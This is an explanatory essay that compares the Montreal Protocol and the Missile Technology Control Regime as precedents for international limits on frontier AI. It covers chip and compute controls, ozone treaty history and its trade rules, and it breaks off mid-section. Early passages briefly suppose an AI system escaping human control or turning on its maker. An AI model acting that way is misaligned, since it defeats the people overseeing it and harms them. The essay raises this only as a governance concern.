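# The Montreal Protocol and the Missile Technology Control Regime as precedents for governing frontier AI

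## What the two regimes are and why they are compared with AI

The Montreal Protocol and the Missile Technology Control Regime are international agreements from 1987 that restrict what countries may make or sell. The first protects the ozone layer, and the second slows the spread of missiles. Researchers who study how states might govern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have cited both as precedents.

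The Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty that limits each country's production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, sprays and foams. The Protocol grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to share research on the ozone layer. According to *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), every state has joined the Protocol, bringing it to 198 parties, and they have phased out 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances it covers.

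The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) describes itself on its website as an "informal political understanding". Because it is not a treaty, its 35 member states are called partners rather than parties. They include Russia and India but not China. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, the United States put its own controls on missile technology in 1982. Five years later, the G7 countries set up a common version. Each partner applies a shared export policy and a shared list of goods through its own laws and at its own discretion, and the regime has no secretariat or inspectors. The list covers complete rockets and drones above a certain range and payload, as well as the parts, materials, software and machines used to make them. The founders were concerned about missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and in 1992 the partners extended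 this concern to chemical and biological weapons.

### Dual use, in refrigerators and in rockets

A dual-use technology has both accepted uses and uses that governments want to prevent. Rockets are a clear example. A space-launch vehicle carries a satellite and a ballistic missile carries a warhead, but their technology is, in the MTCR's words, "virtually identical". Some buyers want the harmful use, so an exporter has to guess what a buyer intends now and what that country's next government will intend in ten years.

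CFCs fit the phrase only loosely, because the harm they caused did not depend on what the buyer intended. People bought refrigerators in 1980 to keep food cold. The damage came later, when the gas leaked out. That damage served nobody's purpose and reached every country, including those that hardly used CFCs.

Frontier AI has both problems at once. Like rocket technology, it can be used for good or harm, since a model that helps a chemist with a medicine may help someone else with a poison. Some researchers also fear a system that escapes human control altogether, which, like the ozone hole, would harm everybody, including its maker. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly describes a threat on the scale of nuclear or biological weapons, combined with the economic sacrifice that environmental rules demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022),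 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that AI's countless non-military applications set it apart from missiles and landmines. A government can put rocket engines on a control list without disrupting most of the economy, but it would struggle to do the same with a technology that hospitals, banks and schools all use.

### What goes into frontier AI, and what comes out

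Both agreements rely on input control, which means restricting the materials, parts, equipment or knowledge needed to make something rather than its use. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts the production of refrigerant gases rather than policing leaks from individual refrigerators. Applying this approach to frontier AI requires identifying its inputs.

Developing frontier AI depends on five main inputs: AI chips, training compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. AI chips are specialised processors, which developers use by the thousand. Training compute is the number of calculations those chips perform while a model learns, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

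Chips are the AI input that most resembles a rocket engine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item that the main nuclear suppliers' group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75 per cent of the world's AI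 computing capacity, China at 15 per cent and the European Union at 5 per cent.

Frontier training is also easier to regulate because it takes too much computation to do by accident or with a few chips at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Belfield gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At the same rate, those sixteen chips would have taken about forty years to train it.

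Data, algorithms and expertise are harder to control than hardware because they can spread without a physical shipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that non-proliferation in AI usually refers to chips, and proposes extending it to algorithmic secrets and the most valuable training data. Encryption is a discouraging precedent. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the knowledge spread anyway through academic publications and open-source software, and that the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. It also predicts that experts will take their knowledge of frontier AI to whichever country offers the best pay and the best machines.

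Training an AI model produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. A developer may publish the weights, or keep them and sell access to the model over a network while running it on its own computers. It can quickly cut off a customer's access, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. CFCs and rockets cannot be copied this way, because every extra tonne of gas and every extra missile needs its own materials. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds no direct parallel in the nuclear field either, and notes that the release of weights could undermine controls on hardware.

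### Stopping everyone, and stopping others

It is easy to lump the two agreements together as "limits on dangerous technology". They have different aims.

The Montreal Protocol aims to end the use and production of CFCs by all its parties, in rich and poor countries alike. The Missile Technology Control Regime aims to keep missile technology from spreading to other countries. Its guidelines cover exports and do not oblige the United States, France or Russia to scrap any of their own missiles. CNAS likewise distinguishes bans, which forbid states to develop or produce a weapon, from non-proliferation regimes, which keep others from acquiring the underlying technology.

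An agreement's aim determines who has to agree to it. A treaty to stop everyone from doing something needs the consent of every state that could do it, and each gives up something it could have had, whereas an agreement to stop others needs only the suppliers, who give up only sales. The second kind is much easier to start but also easier to resent, because the countries it restricts had no say. Hatz reports the same complaint about the nuclear order and about proposals for a club of advanced AI states.

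People who write about AI want both kinds of regime, sometimes in the same document. Export controls on chips are of the second kind, like the Missile Technology Control Regime. They do nothing about a danger that starts in the exporter's own laboratories. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 opinion piece in Persuasion, makes roughly this objection and asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than human beings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches. Its members would stop large training runs at home and refuse chips to states that stay out. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security described a different bargain to the news site CyberScoop in 2026. Members would control where chips go and who trains very capable models, and in return would get easier access to those models for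 peaceful work.

### Who draws the comparison, and what it can show

The Montreal Protocol has more supporters as a precedent for AI governance than the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to confine the most advanced AI research to a single international body, cites the world's move from CFCs to safer substitutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and money for poorer countries, but warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. Finke includes the treaty in a survey of how international agreements end. Belfield lists the MTCR among the analogues for controls on AI chips.

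*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the best-known set of case studies, covers neither regime. It covers the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods. For each, it describes the purpose, powers, governance and response to violations. The paper is limited to security agreements about dual-use technology, which excludes the Montreal Protocol. The Missile Technology Control Regime would have qualified, and it most resembles Wassenaar, which also works by consensus among exporters. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, none of the five required private companies to stop selling a profitable mass-market product. That is a serious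 gap for anyone interested in AI, which private companies build and sell.

A case like this provides only limited evidence. Hatz reviewed 43 works that look for AI lessons in nuclear history and found the comparison useful even where the technologies differed, because it supplied concepts, provided warnings about approaches that had failed, and made ambitious proposals discussable. Hatz also lists three limits: history offers no counterfactual, there is usually only one case of each thing, and the surviving record may be biased. The ozone treaty illustrates the first limit. Nobody can simulate the diplomacy of 1987 with one clause removed to learn whether that clause mattered, although scientists can simulate an atmosphere without the treaty. UNEP cites one such study, in which harmful ultraviolet radiation could have grown about fivefold over this century. People also cite the ozone treaty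 largely because it worked, which creates a selection problem.

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said the precedents show that governments have done similar things before, but not that doing it again would be easy. The talk contrasted a CFC market of around $10 billion with a stock-market value of $4 trillion for Nvidia alone. The AI industry does have far more to lose, but the ratio of 400 to 1 means little because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company's shares. Scher's own estimate of the gap was closer to thirtyfold.

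### Six questions for the cases

Whether either agreement is a useful precedent for AI depends on which conditions made it work or fail, and whether AI meets them. A loose resemblance between AI and CFCs or rockets is not enough. Six questions cover most of these conditions. They overlap with the criteria in CNAS, which sorts the conditions for arms control into whether states want it and whether they can carry it out.

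An agreement needs little enforcement if each state gains from restraint whatever the others do. If a state gains only when its rivals also hold back, it will want proof that they are doing so. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is a small benefit for a large sacrifice. Scher replies that even a selfish state should not want a superintelligence, because it would turn on its maker. That argument persuades only governments that already expect this to happen, and many do not.

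One test is whether the inputs are few and come from few places. Today's AI chips meet it better than almost anything else a government might want to control. It is less certain that they will continue to, because a buyer that suppliers refuse has a strong reason to build its own industry, as China is doing.

The two regimes differ in whether lawful uses of the controlled technology can be replaced. Other chemicals can do a CFC's job in a refrigerator, but only a rocket can put a satellite into orbit, so the missile regime has had to accommodate space programmes. With AI, the hope is that people could keep running existing models while the training of more powerful ones is restricted.

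Breaches of a treaty can be hard to detect. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues note that it took defectors to expose it. For AI, the difficulty depends on the size of the data centre. Scher and colleagues think that one with 100,000 advanced chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

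A country loses little by staying outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The regime's guidelines do not distinguish between exports to partners and exports to non-partners, and according to the MTCR, membership does not entitle a partner to another partner's technology. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, restricts trade with non-parties. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips the reward for joining an AI agreement.

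Both regimes can update their rules. The ozone treaty's parties have amended it five times, most recently in 2016, when they agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. These had replaced many of the banned gases, and the MAGIC proposal cites them as a safer substitute, but they turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Technical experts revise the missile regime's list continually, as the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* describes, but every decision needs the agreement of all 35 partners. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) found that consensus became harder to reach after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. AI would put heavy demands on any such procedure, because better algorithms draw more capability from the same amount of compute each year. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore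 allow steadily stronger models unless somebody had the authority to lower it.

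## The ozone agreement and why governments and industry accepted it

Governments argued about CFCs for thirteen years before they agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol. By then the United States, which used the most CFCs, had become the keenest to restrict them, and DuPont, which made the most, supported a treaty limiting its own product. Using the protocol as a model for AI assumes that governments and companies could find similar motives to accept limits.

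### From a theory to a ban on spray cans

CFCs were first adopted as safer refrigerants. Earlier refrigerants tended to catch fire or poison people, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, an article comparing the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Manufacturers later put CFCs in air conditioners and, above all, in spray cans, where the gas pushed out the deodorant or hairspray.

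In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory of what happens to CFCs after they are released. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom is unchanged after destroying an ozone molecule and can destroy another, so a little gas can do a great deal of damage. Some CFCs also last for a century or more. Scientists had linked ozone loss with skin cancer only three years earlier, and one estimate was that a 1 per cent loss of ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

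Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and the industry argued that another year's delay would do no harm. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted. Sunstein attributes this to the harm being easy to picture and the sacrifice being small. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm people by damaging the ozone layer. The next year the agency banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent.

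This was a large cut, because the United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. It was also the easy one, and refrigerators, air conditioners and foams went on using CFCs. The European Community, meanwhile, offered little more than voluntary codes. Its public was fairly indifferent, its chemical companies warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, and Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, many of them from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Europe soon replaced the United States as the main source of emissions.

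American leadership in these years was inconsistent. The government lost interest in new controls after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, and in 1982 members of its delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. When the United States began pushing for an agreement in 1983, it asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans refused, and the talks remained deadlocked through 1984.

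### The ozone hole and the deal of 1987

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on any chemical. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey published the unexpected finding that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. A 1986 review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone elsewhere too. By 1987 the Antarctic "hole" had grown to the size of the United States.

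When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, they had a plausible mechanism for ozone loss and an alarming measurement, but scientists had not yet firmly linked the two. In an account by the International Science Council (2022), the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon recalls that aircraft were still taking measurements over Antarctica during the signing. The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had set up to examine the evidence, did not report until 1988. The scientific consensus that *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits for the treaty's success was therefore weaker at the time than people now tend to assume.

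The United States asked for a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, and the European Community for a freeze. Some American officials privately preferred the freeze too, but the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half, and then the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal on 8 September 1987. Eight days later, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol to cut CFCs by half.

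The 1987 protocol capped each industrial country's production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then at 20 per cent below those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below from mid-1998. It also froze production and consumption of three halons, related chemicals used to put out fires, from 1992.

The treaty gave developing countries easier terms. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty therefore let developing countries increase their CFC consumption for ten years, up to 0.3 kilograms a person, before their own cuts began. Restrictions on trade with non-members and, later, a fund for poorer members gave them further reasons to join.

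### What the United States expected to gain

Inside the Reagan administration, the budget office was sceptical of strict controls and the EPA favoured them. According to an American official who took part, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers broke the deadlock. It put the value of preventing future skin cancer deaths far above the cost of controls, even on the industry's own estimate. The EPA's figures, which Sunstein takes from the economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), also put the benefits of controls above the costs. They compare the United States making the treaty's cuts alone with every country making them.

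| Effect on the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars | United States cuts alone | All parties cut |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The cost is the same in both columns because the United States would make the same cuts either way. Acting alone would have returned about $65 for every dollar spent, so the policy would have paid for itself even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold. If other countries joined, Americans would gain another $2.2 trillion at no further cost. Washington therefore had a strong incentive to recruit them, but it did not need to wait for them before making its own cuts.

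Nearly all of the value of controlling CFCs lay in health. The EPA expected that without controls, more than five million Americans would die from skin cancer by 2165, and there would be more than 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFCs would reduce the deaths to about 200,000 and the cataract cases to about two million.

The physical projections show that American cuts alone would have delayed ozone loss but not prevented it. With no controls anywhere, the ozone layer would have been 15.7 per cent thinner by 2050. American cuts alone would have reduced that loss to 10.4 per cent, and the treaty would have reduced it to 1.9 per cent. By 2100, the loss would have reached 50 per cent without controls and 49 per cent with American cuts alone, because other countries' emissions would have offset nearly all the benefit. With the treaty, it would have been 1.2 per cent. Even so, the delay from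 American cuts alone would have been worth far more than $21 billion.

These numbers deserve some suspicion. Many of the people who benefit in a projection to 2165 had not been born in 1987, so the total depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The EPA chose a fairly low rate, and Sunstein concedes that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. His own rough figures for the whole world, which build on a 1997 Canadian study and run only to 2060, are much more modest. They put the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, less than the EPA had projected for the United States alone, and the costs at $235 billion. The treaty still looks like a bargain on these figures, with benefits nearly five times its costs.

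Economists often model treaties as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. Sunstein argues that the United States was not in one because it had no incentive to defect. Many countries cut their CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required, though some may have done so because they saw the treaty coming. An agreement was still worth having because European governments wanted only a freeze, some countries would make large cuts only if others did, and developing countries wanted compensation. Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein does on enforcement and on "leakage", the risk that production moves to a country without limits. The two views are largely compatible, since self-interest led the United States to act but could not stop production from moving elsewhere.

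The case for acting alone may be the part of the ozone precedent that carries over least well to AI. American CFC cuts alone would have prevented about a third of the ozone loss expected by 2050, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause in AI would gain only about six months. Giving up CFCs also did not put a country behind its rivals in anything that mattered to its security.

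### Why DuPont changed sides

Few companies produced CFCs. Parker and Young, in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, count this among the treaty's advantages because fewer actors could block a deal. The position of DuPont, the largest producer, therefore mattered a great deal.

DuPont spent the 1970s arguing that the evidence was too weak for strict controls, although American producers also began to look for substitutes. In 1986 DuPont publicly supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. It still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent hazard and described the freeze as a precaution. In March 1988, days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

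The European Community speculated that the Reagan administration was pushing for strict controls because American firms "had secretly developed substitutes". Some circumstantial evidence supports a milder version of this suspicion. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American firms probably expected to do better than foreign ones in a market for replacements. DuPont also warned that any agreement had to be as broad as possible, or production would move to countries that had not signed. A company hoping to sell a more expensive substitute would want a broad agreement.

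The 1978 ban had already taken away the company's American market for aerosol propellants, so the company had less to lose from a treaty than ICI did and more reason to have started research. It also had a reputation to protect. Sunstein thinks public relations and commercial opportunity both played a part, but says the reasons for the shift remain unclear.

No single motive explains both of DuPont's decisions. The company seems to have made the 1986 decision mostly in response to regulation and markets, since nobody had yet established what caused the ozone hole and DuPont was still playing down the danger. Science is a more plausible motive for the 1988 decision because of the timing, though by then the treaty already required DuPont's main customers to halve their consumption. The motives of AI companies that ask governments to regulate them are similarly uncertain. These companies also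 have more at stake than DuPont did, because CFCs were one of its many products, while frontier models are most of what some AI companies sell.

### Whether the substitutes came first

A common explanation is that the treaty was easy because replacements for CFCs were already available. Parker and Young list affordable substitutes among the advantages that climate negotiators cannot easily copy. Sunstein links the industry's change of position in 1986 to progress on safe alternatives. If they are right, the precedent offers little help in restricting a technology that has no replacement yet.

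The economist Eugenie Dugoua disputes this. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) tests whether the treaty followed the innovation or caused it. The study compares molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to the ozone layer. A rise in patents on CFC substitutes after 1987 could reflect a general increase in chemical patenting, but anything that affected industrial chemistry in general should have affected both groups.

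The two groups diverged after governments signed the Protocol. In an earlier version of the study, patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. According to a summary of the findings, the treaty and its later revisions set off almost all of the research on CFC substitutes.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the ozone hole, the treaty and the prospect of national laws all arrived within a few years of one another. Comparing CFC substitutes with other molecules cannot separate their effects, because all three concerned CFCs and not the other molecules. Second, a company that had secretly developed substitutes might have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market, though this would not explain the growth in scientific articles as easily.

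Both sides may be partly right. A chemist may know that a molecule would work in a refrigerator long before a company knows how to make it cheaply by the tonne, or has any reason to find out. By 1986, DuPont could have made enough progress to be confident of finding substitutes and still have had most of the work ahead of it. Sunstein's evidence on costs fits this reading, because new technology made the treaty even cheaper than the EPA had expected.

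This history is a more encouraging precedent for AI than the popular version. Governments imposed a limit before a substitute was finished, and the limit gave companies a reason to finish one. But the precedent only helps if a substitute can be found. In 1987 people knew what a refrigerant had to do, whereas researchers disagree about what a safe replacement for the most powerful AI systems would look like.

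### Starting low and tightening

The 1987 cuts would not have saved the ozone layer by themselves. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations, called the Protocol a "start and strengthen" treaty. Its parties brought the deadlines for industrial countries forward at meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992.

| Agreement | CFCs, against 1986 levels | Halons, against 1986 levels |
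|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, phase-out by 2000 | 50% cut from 1995, phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 1994 |

Within five years, the parties had replaced a plan to halve CFCs by 1998 with a plan to eliminate them by 1996. In London they also added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two common solvents. In Copenhagen they added the pesticide methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which had served as a first replacement for CFCs and did less damage to ozone. Developing countries followed on their later timetable, and the International Science Council reports that all 142 had phased out CFCs and halons by 2010.

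The Montreal Protocol's "adjustment" procedure made its controls much easier to tighten. To add a new chemical, the parties must amend the treaty, and each state then decides whether to ratify the amendment. To speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, they only have to agree on an adjustment. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can be enough, and the result binds every party without new ratification. An AI treaty that limits training compute would need a similar procedure. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which works by consensus, does not have one.

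Dugoua's research suggests why governments kept agreeing to deeper cuts. Each round of cuts created a market for substitutes, and research into them made the next round cheaper, so governments could accept a target they would have rejected a few years earlier. ICI, for example, had been behind much of Britain's resistance in the 1980s, but by the time of the London meeting it saw substitutes as a business opportunity. The European Community, which had wanted only a freeze in 1987, now pressed for a clear timetable for complete elimination.

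Charles Sabel and David Victor centre their explanation on this kind of learning. In their book *Fixing the Climate*, as the International Science Council describes it, they argue that the treaty started from a "thin" consensus about the danger and left most of the details open. Chemical companies and local regulators had to work out how to replace CFCs in each use, and regular reviews let the parties learn which attempts had worked. A country that missed its targets did not face immediate punishment, which made it safer to report problems. Victor complains that people have drawn "the wrong lessons" from the treaty by overlooking this. The argument explains well how the phase-out worked in practice, but it explains less well why anybody signed in 1987, before any of the learning had happened.

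The tightening also had limits. Farmers used methyl bromide to sterilise soil, and American growers, including strawberry growers, lobbied hard to keep it. They won exemptions wherever losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption", a much looser test than the parties had applied to CFCs. The science on methyl bromide was good enough, but its users were organised and did not want a substitute, so they delayed its elimination by years.

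### Science, leadership and self-interest

Governments had the same scientific evidence but disagreed about how to respond, so science cannot fully explain their decisions. British researchers discovered the ozone hole, yet the British government was among the leading opponents of deep cuts. The evidence influenced governments by changing what they thought they would lose, which varied with who lived in their countries and what their companies sold. Sunstein notes, for example, that skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, which may have given some developing countries less reason to care.

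The best evidence that governments acted out of self-interest on ozone comes from the climate negotiations of the 1990s that produced the Kyoto Protocol, when the United States and Europe more or less swapped roles. The Americans, who had pressed for strict limits on CFCs, resisted limits on greenhouse gases, while the Europeans, who had urged everyone to wait for more research on ozone, wanted to go ahead. Cost explains the American reversal better than environmental leadership or deference to scientists, either of which should have led the United States to behave the same way both times. Prominent American studies estimated that Kyoto would cost the country much more than it would gain.

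Ozone and climate are only two cases, and they differ in many other ways. In a comment on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison plays down those differences and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. The second objection weakens Sunstein's argument less than it might seem to, because his claim is that officials believed the numbers, which they could have done even if the numbers were wrong.

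Self-interest also does not explain the size of the 1987 cut, since American officials who had access to the same analyses disagreed about whether to seek a freeze or something stronger. The policy scholar Edward Parson, whose history of the negotiations Sunstein relies on, gives most of the credit for the 50 per cent figure to a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against growing opposition at home and abroad. With more timid negotiators, the treaty might well have begun as a freeze. It is unclear whether it would then have tightened as fast, but a freeze would have given companies a much weaker reason to look for substitutes.

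### What has happened to the ozone layer

The treaty worked. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has been falling since about 2000. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) puts the decline at about a third, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The International Science Council cites models in which the treaty prevents around two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

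The Montreal Protocol has also limited global warming, although that was not its purpose. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Parker and Young describe simulations in which CFC use kept growing and the gases themselves added 1.7°C of warming by the end of the century. Stronger ultraviolet radiation also stunted plants, which then absorbed less carbon dioxide, adding another 0.8°C. The treaty has therefore prevented an estimated 2.5°C of warming. The 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons should avoid a further 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100, according to the UN-backed assessment that Braun (2023) reported in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*.

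The ozone hole still opens every southern spring, and its size in a single year is little guide to the treaty's effect. In 2025 it was among the smallest in decades. WMO (2026) reports that the peak shortfall of ozone that year was 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. In 2026 the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA (2026), attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

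Full recovery will take decades because the old gases break down slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment for the treaty expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In November 2026, ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* reported that researchers estimate the Antarctic hole will recover in the 2070s. The full version of the treaty's next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, is due at the end of this year.

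Part of the risk of delay comes from the treaty's exemption for feedstocks, the controlled chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of feedstock would escape and that its use would decline. Instead, its use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now leaks, according to a *Nature Communications* study reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At that rate, the leaks would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That date must use a different measure of recovery from the 2022 assessment's 2040, so the seven-year delay is the more useful figure.

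## The ozone treaty's trade rules and fund

The feedstock exemption comes from how the Montreal Protocol defines "production" and "consumption", the two quantities it limits. These limits bind only countries that join. To persuade others to join, the parties restricted trade with non-members and set up a fund for poorer members.

### How the treaty counts chemicals

*Article 1*, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, defines production as the amount of a controlled chemical that a country makes, minus the amounts it destroys by approved methods or uses up entirely as feedstock. Recycled amounts do not count as production. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so a country that imports nothing and exports everything it makes has a consumption of zero. The 1987 text subtracted only destroyed amounts, and the parties added the feedstock exemption later.

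The treaty also weights each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, a country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that weight and adds up the results for each group of similar chemicals. The limit applies to the group total, so each government could start with whichever cuts were cheapest. Halon 1301, for example, has a weight of 10 and halon 1211 a weight of 3, so a country that gave up one tonne of the first could make three more tonnes of the second.

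Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, which has a weight of 1. Its factories use 15 tonnes as feedstock. It imports 20 tonnes and exports 30, of which 10 go to a country outside the treaty.

| Tonnes of CFC-11 | Before 1993 | From 1 January 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 100 | 100 |
| Used as feedstock | −15 | −15 |
| **Production** | **85** | **85** |
| Imports | +20 | +20 |
| Exports that count as a deduction | −30 | −20 |
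| **Consumption** | **75** | **85** |

Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 3*, exports to non-parties stop counting as a deduction when a country calculates its consumption from 1 January 1993 onward. Each tonne of CFCs sold to a non-party then uses up a tonne of the seller's own allowance, so a country cannot meet its consumption limit by shipping its surplus to non-parties.

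Limiting both production and consumption closes a gap that either limit alone would leave open. If the treaty had limited only production, a rich country could have shut its CFC factories and bought the same gas from a non-party. In *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange, Scott Barrett argues that limits on consumption reduce this leakage and make it less profitable to stay outside the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, counted only the emissions produced inside each country.

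A limit on training compute would need definitions as exact as these, because anything the formula leaves out can still grow, as feedstock use did.

### Essential uses and licences

The 1996 phase-out of CFCs in industrial countries allowed exemptions for uses that the parties agreed were essential. In 1992 they agreed that a use would qualify only if health, safety or the functioning of society depended on it and no acceptable alternative was available. Asthma inhalers qualified for many years because patients could not go without them while companies developed and tested a new propellant.

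If a country fails to stop producing a chemical for ordinary uses on time, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A* requires it to ban exports of its used, recycled and reclaimed stocks of that chemical, unless they are going to be destroyed. These stocks then stay in the country, where they can replace new production.

These exceptions create a problem at the border, because a cylinder of legal CFC looks like an illegal one. Governments had no common permit system to tell the two apart for their first decade under the treaty, until they agreed on one in the Montreal Amendment of 1997. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4B* requires each party to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals, from 2000 at the earliest. Developing countries could take a few years longer for some substances. Parties must tell the Secretariat once their system is running, and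 the Secretariat circulates a list of those that have done so. The parties have since extended the requirement to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).

The British guidance *Applying for a licence to import or export ozone-depleting substances* shows how narrow the remaining trade has become. A company can get a licence for feedstock, laboratory work, or halons in aircraft fire extinguishers and military equipment. It may export inhalers that contain these gases but not import them, and it may import gas due for destruction but not export it.

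### What Article 4 bans

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the treaty's rules on trade with non-parties. Since 1 January 1990, every party has had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from these countries. A chemical company that moved its factory to a country outside the treaty would therefore lose its customers in countries that had joined.

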